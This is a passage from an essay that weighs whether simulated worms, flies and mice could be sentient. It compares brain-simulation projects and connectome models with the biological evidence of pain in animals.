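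Golosio and colleagues also ran a model of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million point neurons and 24 billion synapses, about 15 times slower than real time. They checked that the pattern of spikes agreed with the pattern produced by an earlier version of their software. This is a sensible way to look for programming errors, but it doesn't test whether the model behaves like a real macaque's cortex.

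| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Slowdown factor | Source of the wiring | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain rat cortex, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | Compartmental | IBM Blue Gene | About 860 for a later model of the same area | Contacts between traced cell shapes, thinned to match statistics | Experiments not used to adjust the model |
| K computer cerebellum, 2020 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | 82,944 nodes | 578 | General anatomy of the cerebellum | Activity during an eye reflex |
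| Digital Twin Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 GPUs | 65–118.8 | Human brain scans | Match with fMRI |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | 32 GPUs | About 15 | Anatomical studies of connections between areas | Agreement with older software |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Compartmental | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 | Atlas of connections between regions | Technical feasibility |
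| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not stated | Human diffusion scans | Plots of 5,638 neurons' spikes |

### Size, detail and fidelity

A simulation's size is how many neurons and synapses it has, its detail is how much of each one it represents, and its fidelity is how well it predicts what the living brain does. News reports usually emphasise size, and sometimes detail, but neither guarantees fidelity.

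The macaque and mouse models have nearly the same number of synapses but differ in detail. The macaque model ran on 32 GPUs, while the mouse model needed most of a supercomputer, largely because its neurons have hundreds of compartments. In principle, the extra detail lets the mouse model represent a drug that blocks one type of ion channel, but this does not mean the model would predict the drug's effect correctly.

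More detail does not always improve predictions. In 2020, Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute built two versions of the 230,000-neuron visual column with the same wiring, one using compartmental neurons and the other using point neurons. They compared both with recordings from awake mice viewing images. For the questions they studied, the two versions reproduced the neurons' firing rates about equally well. The extra detail might still improve other predictions, such as how the neurons respond to a drug or change with learning.

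Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations. They suggest testing a model on neural activity that its makers did not use to fit it, connecting it to a body to compare its behaviour with the animal's, and checking whether it responds as the animal does when someone switches particular neurons on or off. Of the runs in the table, Blue Brain's came closest to passing the first test, and it was by far the smallest. None of the runs controlled a body that moves around and looks after itself.

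Even a perfect emulation would not reproduce an animal's spikes exactly for long. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model of one hemisphere of the human cortex, with 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses. Changing a single spike in the model affected the network almost as quickly as the delays between neurons allowed. If real brains are as sensitive, any tiny disturbance would soon make two identical brains diverge. A fair test therefore has to compare typical patterns and responses, such as how a group of cells usually reacts to a burn.

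For similar reasons, statistical wiring does not by itself prevent a simulation from being sentient. No two mice have the same connectome, yet nearly everyone who thinks one healthy mouse feels pain thinks the others do too. A model with the right general rules might feel what some possible mouse would feel, without copying any actual mouse. It would lack a particular animal's memories, but pain doesn't require memories. It is hard to know, though, whether the rules are right. An atlas that gives the number of fibres between two regions may omit a rule about which cells those fibres reach, and the animal might need that rule to tell a burn from a touch.

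### What this means for a simulated mouse

Few scientists doubt that mice are sentient, so premise 1 is much safer for a mouse than for a fly. The case for a simulated mouse depends mainly on whether the model captures what makes mice sentient and whether a computer can realise it.

The Fugaku model has only about a seventh of a mouse's neurons. It leaves out the brainstem and other structures beneath the cortex that help control arousal, pain and emotion. If feeling depends on the cortex working together with these structures, the model lacks something essential. Even if the cortex alone is enough, the model lacks neuromodulators and synapses that change, so its neurons would fail the replacement test that follows from Chalmers's argument.

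The simulated cortex also has no body to move, so there is almost no behavioural evidence about whether it is sentient. This does not count strongly against sentience, since a paralysed mouse might still feel pain. But people usually suspect that an animal is in pain because of how it acts, and here they are left with the model's anatomy and internal activity. Researchers have not yet shown that this activity matches a mouse's.

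Even so, the possibility is hard to dismiss completely. Suppose someone is 95% confident that mice are sentient and gives premise 3 a 50% chance. The model would then reach Sebo and Long's threshold of one in a thousand if there were about a 0.2% chance that it captured what makes mice sentient. People can reasonably disagree about whether the chance is that high, because nobody has a good way to estimate it. Birch's framework instead requires evidence, including evidence about what might harm the being. Nobody can yet say which states of the simulated cortex would be unpleasant if it felt anything. Researchers plan to use the model to study epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease, which could make this easier to judge because they would be deliberately reproducing conditions that harm living mice.

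## Simulated worms and flies: how they work and what they do

Simulated worms and flies are much smaller than the mouse cortex on Fugaku, but some have bodies that crawl, walk, groom or eat, and wiring copied from a connectome. People can therefore compare them with the living animal. The comparison is difficult because when a simulated fly walks up to a piece of fruit, the walking may come from the copied wiring or from something the programmers added. Only walking that comes from the copied wiring would be evidence for premise 2, the claim that the model reproduces whatever makes the animal sentient.

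### Why the worm's wiring was not enough

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long. When White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, they listed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how the worm uses this small network to search for food that has disappeared, find its preferred temperature, sleep, and learn to avoid smells that came with something harmful. No simulation does all of this yet, forty years after the connectome was published.

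One reason is that the wiring doesn't show how each cell responds to its inputs. Most of the worm's neurons probably don't fire spikes. They pass on gradual changes in voltage, so the usual point-neuron model, with its threshold and reset, is wrong for them. To find the right one, researchers have to measure the cell's ion channels with a fine electrode. They can do this for only one or a few cells at a time, in a worm they have cut open and immobilised.

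Another reason is that many signals bypass the synapses. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on distant cells, and researchers have identified 461 pairs of peptides and receptors. Randi and colleagues measured how much this matters by switching on one neuron at a time and recording the activity of others. They used optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons respond to light. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head, they found that signals often did not travel as the connectome would suggest. A perfect copy of the synapses would therefore send some signals to the wrong places.

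Modellers could fill some of these gaps if they had good recordings of the whole nervous system, but a crawling worm bends constantly, which makes it hard to track each cell. In one of the larger datasets, researchers recorded about 150 head neurons in each of about 60 moving worms. They recorded each worm for 16 minutes, taking fewer than two measurements per second.

### Two simulated worms

OpenWorm, the volunteer project that Birch mentions, began in 2011. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a set of exchangeable modules, so someone with better data on one part of the worm can replace that module without rebuilding the rest. One module simulates the nervous system, and another the soft body and the fluid around it. The neurons can be anything from integrate-and-fire cells to compartmental ones with ion channels. Since researchers have measured few of the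 worm's channels, the modellers borrowed many values from similar channels in other animals.

The simulated worm can crawl, and the project compares its movements with those of real worms. But as of the project's 2018 overview, its nervous system sent signals to the muscles that moved its body and received no signals from the body. An injury would therefore not have affected what the simulated worm did next or anything it might have felt.

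In 2024, Zhao and colleagues closed this loop in a model called BAAIWorm. It has 136 neurons, 14 types of ion channel and a body with 96 muscles. The neurons receive signals that depend on how close the worm is to something attractive, such as food. Their activity contracts the muscles, the worm moves, and its new position changes the signals. The simulated worm approaches food along a zigzag path, as real worms do.

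The team built the simulated neurons from data on cell shapes and channels, then adjusted the network to match recordings of activity in living worms, so its match with those recordings is partly a result of the adjustment. The zigzag path towards food is more interesting because it depends on the whole loop of senses, neurons, muscles and surroundings. Still, approaching food is one of many behaviours, and the model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues count it as an important initial success.

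In 2024, Simeon and colleagues instead pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained ordinary artificial neural networks to predict each neuron's next measurement from the earlier ones. Their networks have no ion channels or body. Even if the predictions were excellent, this would still be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's narrow sense, like the language model trained on a diary.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

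A fruit fly's brain has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, but researchers have had surprising success with a much simpler model of it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from the female fly connectome as follows:

1. They gave all 127,400 neurons in their version of the map the same point-neuron equation and the same constants. Every cell rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45, and then pauses for 2.2 milliseconds.
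2. They used software that predicts which transmitter each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits its targets. Cells that release GABA or glutamate inhibit, and all others excite.
3. They set the strength w of each connection from the number of synapses in it: w = ±(number of synapses) × 0.275 millivolts.
4. When a neuron fires, the program waits 1.8 milliseconds and adds w to the input of each target cell. The input then fades over a few milliseconds.

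The team adjusted only the 0.275 and took all the other constants from earlier work on flies. They chose 0.275 so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the tube a fly eats with.

These constants also determine how strongly cells affect one another. One synapse raises a resting cell's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, because the input fades before it has its full effect. The voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for the cell to fire, so around 160 excitatory synapses would have to act on it at once.

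No neuron in the model fires until a researcher stimulates some of them. To simulate the taste of sugar, the team made the sugar-sensing neurons fire at random times at a chosen average rate. They simulated one second of activity 30 times and averaged the results. Each simulated second took about five minutes to compute on a single processor thread.

When the sugar neurons fired 10 times a second, 45 neurons in the brain responded. At 200 times a second, 455 responded, including MN9. Even a very strong taste of sugar therefore left more than 99% of the simulated brain inactive, unlike a living brain.

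To check that the wiring was responsible, the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, which kept the same mix of strong and weak connections but put them in the wrong places. Sugar activated MN9 every time with the real connectome, but in only one of 100 shuffled versions. This shows that not just any network of this size would produce the response.

### Activating and silencing neurons

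Researchers can stimulate or silence a neuron in the model and see how the activity of other neurons changes. They can then do the same in living flies, using light to switch the neurons on or off.

Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could activate MN9. Five of the ten are necessary for a normal response in living flies. The team silenced each of these five in the model, and for three of them MN9's firing fell by more than 20%.

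The best evidence for the model comes from its predictions of results that nobody knew yet. Earlier work had linked a group of the fly's taste neurons, Ir94e, to an attraction to mild salt. In the model, activating these neurons reduced MN9's firing but did not stop its response to very strong sugar, while activating bitter-sensing neurons could stop that response completely. The team then tested living flies. Activating the Ir94e neurons with light made the flies less willing to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar water, but only activating the bitter neurons stopped them eating a solution 20 times stronger.

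Shiu and colleagues also tested the model on the brain circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae when something touches them. They activated 147 touch-sensitive neurons in the model and looked for cells that could drive the neuron that triggers grooming. The cells they found included members of each group that earlier experiments had identified. The model also predicted that one kind of touch neuron would barely activate an important cell in the circuit, despite having 78 synapses onto it, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. Counting synapses along the direct path would have given the wrong answer. The team's explanation, not yet tested in flies, is that the same touch neurons also activate three inhibitory cells.

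Other groups have had similar results. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a connectome-based model of grooming that Gizem Özdil and colleagues used to identify ten types of neuron that probably coordinate the movements. When they activated one inhibitory type in living flies, the flies stopped grooming almost immediately, as the model had predicted.

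### What the accuracy figures count

News reports have given the accuracy of Shiu and colleagues' model as 91% or 95%. The paper's overall figure is 91%, which is the share of the 164 testable predictions that agreed with experiments. A typical prediction is that stimulating a certain type of cell makes MN9 fire, or that silencing another makes a fly less likely to respond to water.

The 95% probably comes from one part of this work, in which the team stimulated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether living flies raised the base of the proboscis:

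| | Fly raised it | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types of neuron have no effect on the proboscis, so always guessing "no" would have been right for 92 types, or 87%. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, with only one false alarm. Its accuracy on predictions outside this experiment was 84%.

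Futurism reported that the model predicted "the motor behavior of the simulated fly" with 95% accuracy. The claim also appears in a text by a co-founder of the company Eon Systems that Human Progress republished. The figure is about whether one small movement happens when someone stimulates one type of cell. Readers could easily take it to mean that the model does what a fly does 95% of the time, which nobody has measured.

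The result seems robust. When the team raised or lowered their one adjustable number by 30%, accuracy fell only to 88% or 85%. The assumption that glutamate inhibits cells matters more. If glutamate excites them in the model, bitter tastes no longer reduce MN9's firing.

### Where the fly model fails

Shiu and colleagues report the model's failures, several of which matter for premise 2. One cell type, which they call Phantom, makes living flies extend the proboscis but has no such effect in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and the team suspect that it works by silencing another inhibitory cell, which frees the cells that drive feeding. This can't happen in the model because the other cell is already silent.

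Another type of neuron, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in living flies but has almost no effect in the model. The team suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, so they reduced the activity of a gene it needs to make them. The flies then behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, so the peptides are probably responsible for its effect on feeding. The model includes Usnea's synapses but not its neuropeptides.

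The model's treatment of dopamine is even more relevant to feeling. Its dopamine and serotonin neurons simply excite their targets, as ordinary excitatory neurons would. Nothing changes how other cells respond and no synapse changes, so the simulated fly can't be hungry or learn to avoid a taste. Bitterness is "aversive" only because it stops a motor neuron from firing.

The model works best where a short chain of cells leads from the senses to a movement. Its success there is good evidence that the wiring explains much of a fly's feeding and grooming reflexes. It is much weaker evidence that the model contains whatever might make bitterness unpleasant for a fly, since people have reflexes that work without any feeling.

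### Bodies that already know how to walk

Raising a proboscis takes one or two motor neurons. Walking is much harder, because six legs have to push against the ground in the right order without tipping the body over. In 2025, researchers at Janelia and Google DeepMind published a physics simulation of a whole fly that can walk and fly. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the simulated fly's movements came from controllers that were trained with reinforcement learning and took simple steering signals as input.

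In reinforcement learning, a program tries movements, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. If the score depends on how closely the legs follow recordings of a real fly, the program can end up walking like a real fly whatever its internal workings. The controllers of the Janelia and DeepMind body contained no connectome, so we can learn about the fly's body and the training method from their lifelike walking, but very little about the fly's brain.

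In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to a simulated body. In its video, a fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and starts eating. Futurism quotes co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling it "a copy of a biological brain" that is "making a body move". He also said the video was neither an animation nor "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology".

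The company's own technical account is much more modest. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing model with 87 joints that its makers based on an X-ray scan of a fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program does the following:

1. It converts events in the virtual world into activity in the matching sensory neurons. For example, if a leg touches something sweet, the sugar neurons fire.
2. It runs the brain model to find out how the rest of the brain responds.
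3. It reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain.
4. It passes these commands to controllers that move the joints, then calculates where the body ends up.

The controllers were trained beforehand to imitate particular movements of real flies, so the brain model chooses among movements that are already available:

| Behaviour in the video | What the brain model provides | What the programmers added |
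|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in the neuron type oDN1, which sets the speed | A controller trained to walk like a real fly |
| Turning | Activity in the neuron types DNa01 and DNa02 | A hand-chosen link between their firing and how sharply the fly turns |
| Grooming | A response to touch that activates a grooming command | Virtual dust, and a controller for the leg movements |
| Eating | Activity in MN9 | Food that activates the sugar neurons, and the link from MN9 to the feeding movement |
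| Seeing | Activity in a model of the visual system | Nothing that makes it matter much, since vision barely affects what the fly does |

Eon Systems compares this to driving a car. If you know the positions of the steering wheel and the pedals, you can predict a lot about where the car will go without simulating the engine. That's a reasonable way to study steering, but it means we learn the least about the brain from the most lifelike part of the video, the movement of the legs. A living fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry signals out of the brain, and many of them act in groups, but Eon uses only a handful.

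Wissner-Gross is right that the brain model came from a connectome and not from reinforcement learning. But his description is misleading about the body, because a controller that learned to imitate flies produces the walking. Someone could also make a similar video without a brain model, by using the same controllers with a few written rules such as "turn towards the sweeter side" and "groom when dusty".

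To find out how much the connectome contributes, someone could replace it with a shuffled one, as Shiu and colleagues did for feeding, and see whether the fly still finds the food. Eon had not published such a test when The Transmitter ran *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In that article, the Janelia neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington had just made a simulated fly walk using the connectome of a worm. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that Eon had released code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, so outsiders could not check the company's work.

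Philip Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter that the simulation is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon also says the work doesn't prove that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does. These statements are more useful for judging the simulation than the video is.

### What the male connectome adds

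The map that Google and Janelia released in September 2026 sorts 166,691 neurons into 11,691 types, according to Qubit.

The most important addition for simulation is the nerve cord, which in a living fly turns the brain's commands into signals for the muscles and sends information from the legs back to the brain. A brain-only model stops at the neurons that carry those commands towards the body, so Eon needed ready-made controllers to do the rest. Mineault calls the nerve cord's inclusion a potential game changer, because a modeller could now connect a simulated nervous system to a virtual body more directly.

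*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a study of another fly's nervous system, suggests how much a brain-only model misses. It reports that the neurons that control a body part are influenced mostly by sensory neurons in the same part. For example, circuits that sense what a leg is doing largely control that leg. Longer connections link these local loops, and brain regions involved in learning and navigation supervise them. The Transmitter quotes one neuroscientist as saying that organs are "basically controlling themselves" with "gentle nudges" from elsewhere.

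If this is right, a simulation that includes the nerve cord might be able to walk without a trained controller. The modeller would still have to know how strongly each motor neuron makes its muscle contract and how the sensory neurons respond to movement, and a wiring diagram doesn't show either. The demonstrations that made the new map famous mostly avoided this problem by leaving out the fly's body and giving the nervous system something else to control.

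The map also lets researchers compare the two sexes. Of the 7,319 neuron types they could match between males and females, only 114 differ. A further 262 types exist only in males and 69 only in females. A simulation based on a single fly therefore still copies most of what male and female flies have in common.

### From a game picture to a key press

Wormuth's Doom program has no simulated legs to move, so it connects the nervous system directly to the game. Each picture stimulates sensory neurons, activity spreads from them through the network, and the program turns the result into key presses, which lead to the next picture. The connectome determines only how the activity spreads. Wormuth had to invent the rules for turning pictures into stimulation and activity into key presses. Suppose the program compared two groups of neurons and pressed the left key whenever the first group fired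 more. If Wormuth swapped the two groups, the same activity would turn the character right, because nothing about a fly makes that activity mean "left". The fly's wiring contains no command to fire a shotgun, so the neurons that control the gun in Doom do something else in a living fly.

The dopamine pulse that follows damage to the player's character is the part of the program most like something in a real fly. Flies learn about smells in a brain region called the mushroom body. A smell activates a small number of cells there, which connect to output neurons that help determine whether the fly approaches or avoids the smell. If a certain kind of dopamine neuron fires at the same time, for instance because of an electric shock, the active connections weaken. The next time the fly meets the smell, the output neurons respond less and the fly is more likely to avoid it.

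Suppose 200 of the roughly 4,200 connections that the Doom program can change are active when the character gets shot, and each has a strength of 1. If the dopamine pulse weakens active connections by 10%, the same picture will later give the output neuron a total input of 180 instead of 200. The other roughly 4,000 connections stay the same, so the change is specific to what was on the screen. This could teach the simulated fly something about danger, but only if the output neuron's activity has a useful effect on the keys.

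So far, the pulse doesn't seem to have taught the fly much. Qubit reports that the fly had not become a very good player after several thousand rounds. Psychologists usually call something a punishment if it makes an animal less likely to repeat what it just did. By that standard, it isn't clear that the pulse is a punishment. Even if it did improve the fly's play, it would not necessarily hurt, since many ordinary programs learn from their mistakes. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, writes that the program also rewards survival, but in the post that Gizmodo quotes, Wormuth mentions only the signal for damage.

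Wormuth's next project does have a signal for success. He gave the simulated fly $100 to trade bitcoin and split a picture of the price chart between its two eyes. A profit activates 15 reward neurons, and a loss activates two neurons that normally respond to unpleasant events. After a day, the fly had made a dollar. This is weak evidence of ability, since a coin toss could easily do as well over one day.

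### Other games and Mineault's criticism

In the Minecraft version, food, light and attacks become inputs to the nervous system, whose activity controls flight. This is closer to a fly's life than Doom is, since real flies respond to food and light. But someone still had to decide which neurons an attack in Minecraft should stimulate. In another demonstration, Jessica Paquette used the fly's nervous system to play Super Mario 64. Her video shows Mario jumping around and bumping into walls.

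The fly that plays Beat Saber, a game of cutting blocks with a sword in time to music, may be less skilful than it looks. The program had learned only one track, and Mineault says that it hardly uses its visual input. Since the blocks arrive in the same order every time, a program can learn the sequence of movements without seeing them. A simple test would be to cover the simulated eyes. If the fly kept cutting blocks, its success would show nothing about how it sees.

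Mineault identifies two other ways to get impressive behaviour from a connectome. One is to train a very flexible program to pick out whichever parts of the connectome's complicated activity happen to be useful for the game. The other is to train the connectome itself with backpropagation, the usual method for training artificial neural networks, which traces each error back through the network and adjusts the connections that contributed to it. The result may play well, but its connections no longer have the strengths inferred from the fly's synapses, and in Mineault's words, "the connectome is beside the point".

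The games differ from Shiu and colleagues' model mainly in how they are adjusted and tested. Shiu and colleagues adjusted one number, then tested predictions about living flies. A game developer can adjust thousands of numbers until the program plays well, and has no data from living flies playing Doom to compare it with. Better play would therefore be poor evidence that the model had become more like a fly. Mineault is pleased that so many people are trying to get an intact connectome to control behaviour through a full loop of sensing and moving, but he thinks this is still a research problem.

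### Do any of these count as emulations?

Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum for a brain emulation has five requirements. The three models with the best descriptions do reasonably well, but none clearly meets every requirement:

| Requirement | OpenWorm | Zhao and colleagues' worm | Shiu and colleagues' fly brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all neurons | Yes | No, about 45% | About 91% |
| Accurate wiring | Mostly, but the original map combines several worms | Only among the neurons it includes | Yes for chemical synapses, but without gap junctions |
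| Different types of cell | Partly, with many borrowed values | Partly, with 14 types of ion channel | No, except that some excite and others inhibit |
| At least point neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timescale of spikes | Yes, though most worm neurons do not spike | Yes, with the same reservation | Yes |

The fly model has 127,400 of about 140,000 neurons, so it narrowly passes the survey's 90% threshold for a whole brain but not the 95% threshold in the web summary. More seriously, it treats all neurons as the same kind of cell. The 11,691 cell types in the male connectome will not solve this alone, because they show which cells are similar but not how quickly each type fires or what makes it stop.

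Eon's fly gets the same result as the model it uses, because adding a body does not make the neurons more varied. The Doom fly could in principle do better on the first requirement, because its map covers the nerve cord as well as the brain.

The survey also grades models on learning and neuromodulation. The Doom fly has a small advantage here over Shiu and colleagues' model, because it has some synapses that a dopamine signal can change. If an unpleasant experience in a fly depends on that kind of signal, the Doom fly, though a crude program written for fun, may include slightly more of what matters for moral status than the model in *Nature*. But the *Nature* model has passed many tests against living flies, while nobody has shown that the Doom fly learns anything a real fly would.

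## Whether worms, flies, fish and mice are sentient

Premise 1 of the argument for simulated animals is that the living animal is sentient. The biological evidence for this is much better for some of the animals that people simulate than for others.

### How scientists infer feelings

Other animals can't tell us when they are in pain, so scientists look for other evidence of sentience. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) describes this evidence, starting with similarity to humans. The neocortex, a sheet of tissue with six layers, is the part of the human brain most closely linked to experience. Other mammals have one too, and birds have a structure with a different shape but similar connections, so there is wide agreement that mammals and birds are sentient.

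This method works less well for animals more distantly related to humans. Fish have no neocortex, and over 500 million years of evolution separate humans from insects. But a differently built brain might still produce feelings, just as octopuses can see with eyes organised very differently from those of mammals.

For these animals, scientists rely more on behaviour. Reflexes are poor evidence of sentience, because someone who touches a hot stove starts to pull their hand away before they feel any pain. Even a severed octopus arm pulls away from a pinch. These reactions require only nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli by specialised nerve cells called nociceptors.

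Birch and colleagues wrote their review for the British government, which was considering whether to protect octopuses, crabs and their relatives. They used eight criteria:

1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own brain chemicals change its response to harm as they would if it felt pain.
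5. It weighs the risk of harm against the chance of a reward.
6. It protects an injured part of its body in flexible ways.
7. It learns to associate harmful stimuli with neutral ones, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. When injured, it values painkillers, for example by learning to go where it can get them.

No single criterion proves sentience. Birch and colleagues find an animal's efforts to get painkillers especially persuasive but give little weight to nociceptors alone. They count how many criteria an animal meets with high or very high confidence. Three or four count as "substantial" evidence, five or six as "strong" evidence, and seven or eight as "very strong" evidence. Octopuses met seven and true crabs five. Laboratory rats would meet all eight, and jellyfish would not convincingly meet any. A low score can also reflect a lack of research. Penaeid shrimps met only one criterion,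 but scientists have barely studied them.

### Weighing harm against reward

Robert Elwood and colleagues gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, report that stronger shocks made the crabs more likely to leave. It took a higher voltage to drive a crab out of a good shell than a poor one, and also if the crab could smell a predator, whereas a simple reflex would have the same threshold in every shell.

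In another experiment, bumblebees chose between a feeder at room temperature and an unpleasantly hot one. When both offered equally sweet sugar water, nearly all the bees chose the cooler feeder. When the hot one was much sweeter, most chose it despite the heat. The bees chose where to land before they could feel the heat or taste the sugar, so they must have relied on what they had learned. In a follow-up with only ten bees, the bees made the same choices even when the feeders were empty.

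Brown and Birch think such experiments refute the old idea that insects are mere reflex machines but aren't strong evidence of pain. An animal might feel both the heat and the sweetness and follow the stronger feeling, but it could make the same choices if an unconscious signal for sugar suppressed an unconscious signal for heat. Researchers don't know whether people need consciousness to make trade-offs. Pain can even impair these decisions, since it makes people more impatient and more willing to take risks.

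### Tending a wound

A mouse with a burnt paw licks the paw and keeps its weight off it, which probably requires some representation of where the injury is. Birch and colleagues therefore look for rubbing, guarding or grooming at the site of an injury that a reflex wouldn't explain. In one experiment, squid with a crushed fin became more sensitive over their whole bodies, which may show general caution but isn't wound-tending.

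Tending a wound does not prove that an animal feels pain, since even a car can detect which of its tyres is flat without feeling anything. The behaviour is stronger evidence alongside other signs, for example if the animal stops tending the wound after being given a painkiller and seeks out the painkiller when it is hurt again.

### Nematodes

*C. elegans* also makes trade-offs. Researchers put a barrier of copper or fructose, which can harm worms, between the worms and a smell that usually means food. Worms were more likely to cross if the smell was stronger, the barrier was weaker or they hadn't eaten for a few hours. Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025) found in *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* that worms also take effort into account when they choose between bacteria that are easy to digest and bacteria that are hard to digest, and that dopamine is involved.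 *The conscious nematode* adds that worms have short-term and long-term memory and can learn associations involving taste, smell and temperature.

In the worm, unlike the crab, researchers can trace these choices neuron by neuron. According to Brown and Birch, some decisions need only three neurons. One detects the smell, another detects the barrier, and both send signals to a third. If, for example, the smell adds 5 to a total and the barrier subtracts 6, the total is negative and the worm turns back. Hunger weakens a feedback loop that strengthens the barrier's signal, so if the barrier then subtracts only 4, the worm crosses. The worm needs no representation of food to do this, because it responds directly to the chemicals.

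*What if worms were sentient?* (Zalucki, Brown and Key, 2023) traces a similar choice, between food and a repellent chemical, to a circuit of just five neurons. Similar circuits control unconscious reflexes in mammals, such as the stretch reflex. The neurogeneticist Björn Brembs says that a worm's apparent weighing of hunger against the risk of drying out can be explained by a single inhibitory synapse. He warns that as neuroscientists explain more behaviour this way, they may explain away every behavioural criterion for sentience.

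That worry seems exaggerated. Tracing the circuit that makes a mouse lick its burnt paw would also reveal neurons exciting and inhibiting one another, but few people would conclude that the mouse feels nothing. The case for sentience is weaker in the worm because so few neurons explain so much of what it does. Brown and Birch don't rule out that the worm is sentient, but they say its trade-offs have none of the features that would make them good evidence. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024), Birch seems fairly confident that nematodes merely respond to stimuli.

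The worm might still score fairly well on a simple count of criteria, since it has nociceptors and learns by association. That is probably a better reason to distrust the count than to believe that the worm feels pain. Birch and colleagues call their scoring a rule of thumb. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a way to decide when precautions may be warranted, which requires less evidence than showing that an animal feels.

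### Flies

The evidence for flies is much better. Birch, the bee researcher Lars Chittka and others decided to review the evidence on insects after the British government left them out of its 2022 law on animal sentience, according to The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering*. The resulting paper, *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022), applied the same eight criteria to six orders of insects. Adult flies met six criteria, which counts as strong evidence. True crabs, which the law protects, met five. The flies' score is for the whole order, which includes mosquitoes, so researchers may not have tested every criterion in fruit flies.

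The team kept the criteria unchanged so that people could compare insects directly with crabs and octopuses, as a team member explains in the comments on *Short research summary*, an online post about the paper. The tables show how good the evidence is that each kind of insect feels pain, not how much pain it feels, so a higher score for flies doesn't mean that flies suffer more than crabs.

Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka (2022) argue in *Descending control of nociception in insects?* that insect brains can probably also turn down nociception, as mammal brains do. This ability would help an animal ignore a wound while escaping from a predator. If insects have it, a fly's response to harm depends partly on what else is happening to it. One would expect this if the fly felt pain, but the control could also be unconscious.

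Brembs gives an example that looks more like unconscious control. As a male fly courts a female, rising dopamine activity suppresses the neurons that detect threats. The male stays despite the danger, but he may not be weighing it at all, because his brain registers it less and less. Brown and Birch also allow for a conscious version, in which several feelings compete before the animal becomes aware of one, and that feeling drives its behavior.

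Much of the evidence that living flies feel pain depends on learning and on the effects of dopamine. Shiu and colleagues' fly model leaves out both, so this evidence is a poor reason to think that the simulation feels pain.

### The insect's model of its own body

Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, make a different argument for insects, based on the structure of the brain:

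1. In vertebrates, the midbrain combines information from the senses and the body into a model of the animal moving through space. This model is enough for subjective experience.
2. Structures in the insect brain do the same job.
3. So insects have subjective experience too.

Supporters of the midbrain theory point out that children born with almost no cortex still have some abilities that normally involve consciousness. Evidence for the second step comes partly from an experiment in which researchers held a fruit fly in place on a floating ball. As the fly walked, it turned the ball and moved through a virtual scene, while a microscope recorded its brain activity. Cells in a region called the central complex tracked the direction the fly was facing.

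Critics mostly accept that insects keep track of their own bodies in space, which a bee must do to forage and find its way home, but they object to calling this ability consciousness. One critic, the neuroscientist Brian Key, believes feeling depends on structures in the mammalian cortex, so he thinks even fish feel nothing. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse*, acknowledge that nobody has solved the "hard problem" of why any brain process comes with experience, but they think research on the structures involved should continue.

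That is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't support the first step of the argument. A robot vacuum cleaner can also track its position on a map it builds as it moves, and few people think it has experiences. Barron and Klein need to explain what the fly's model has that the robot's lacks. If they can, a simulated fly might have it too. But in Shiu and colleagues' model, no neuron fires without outside stimulation, so the simulated fly has no inner compass running when it is left alone.

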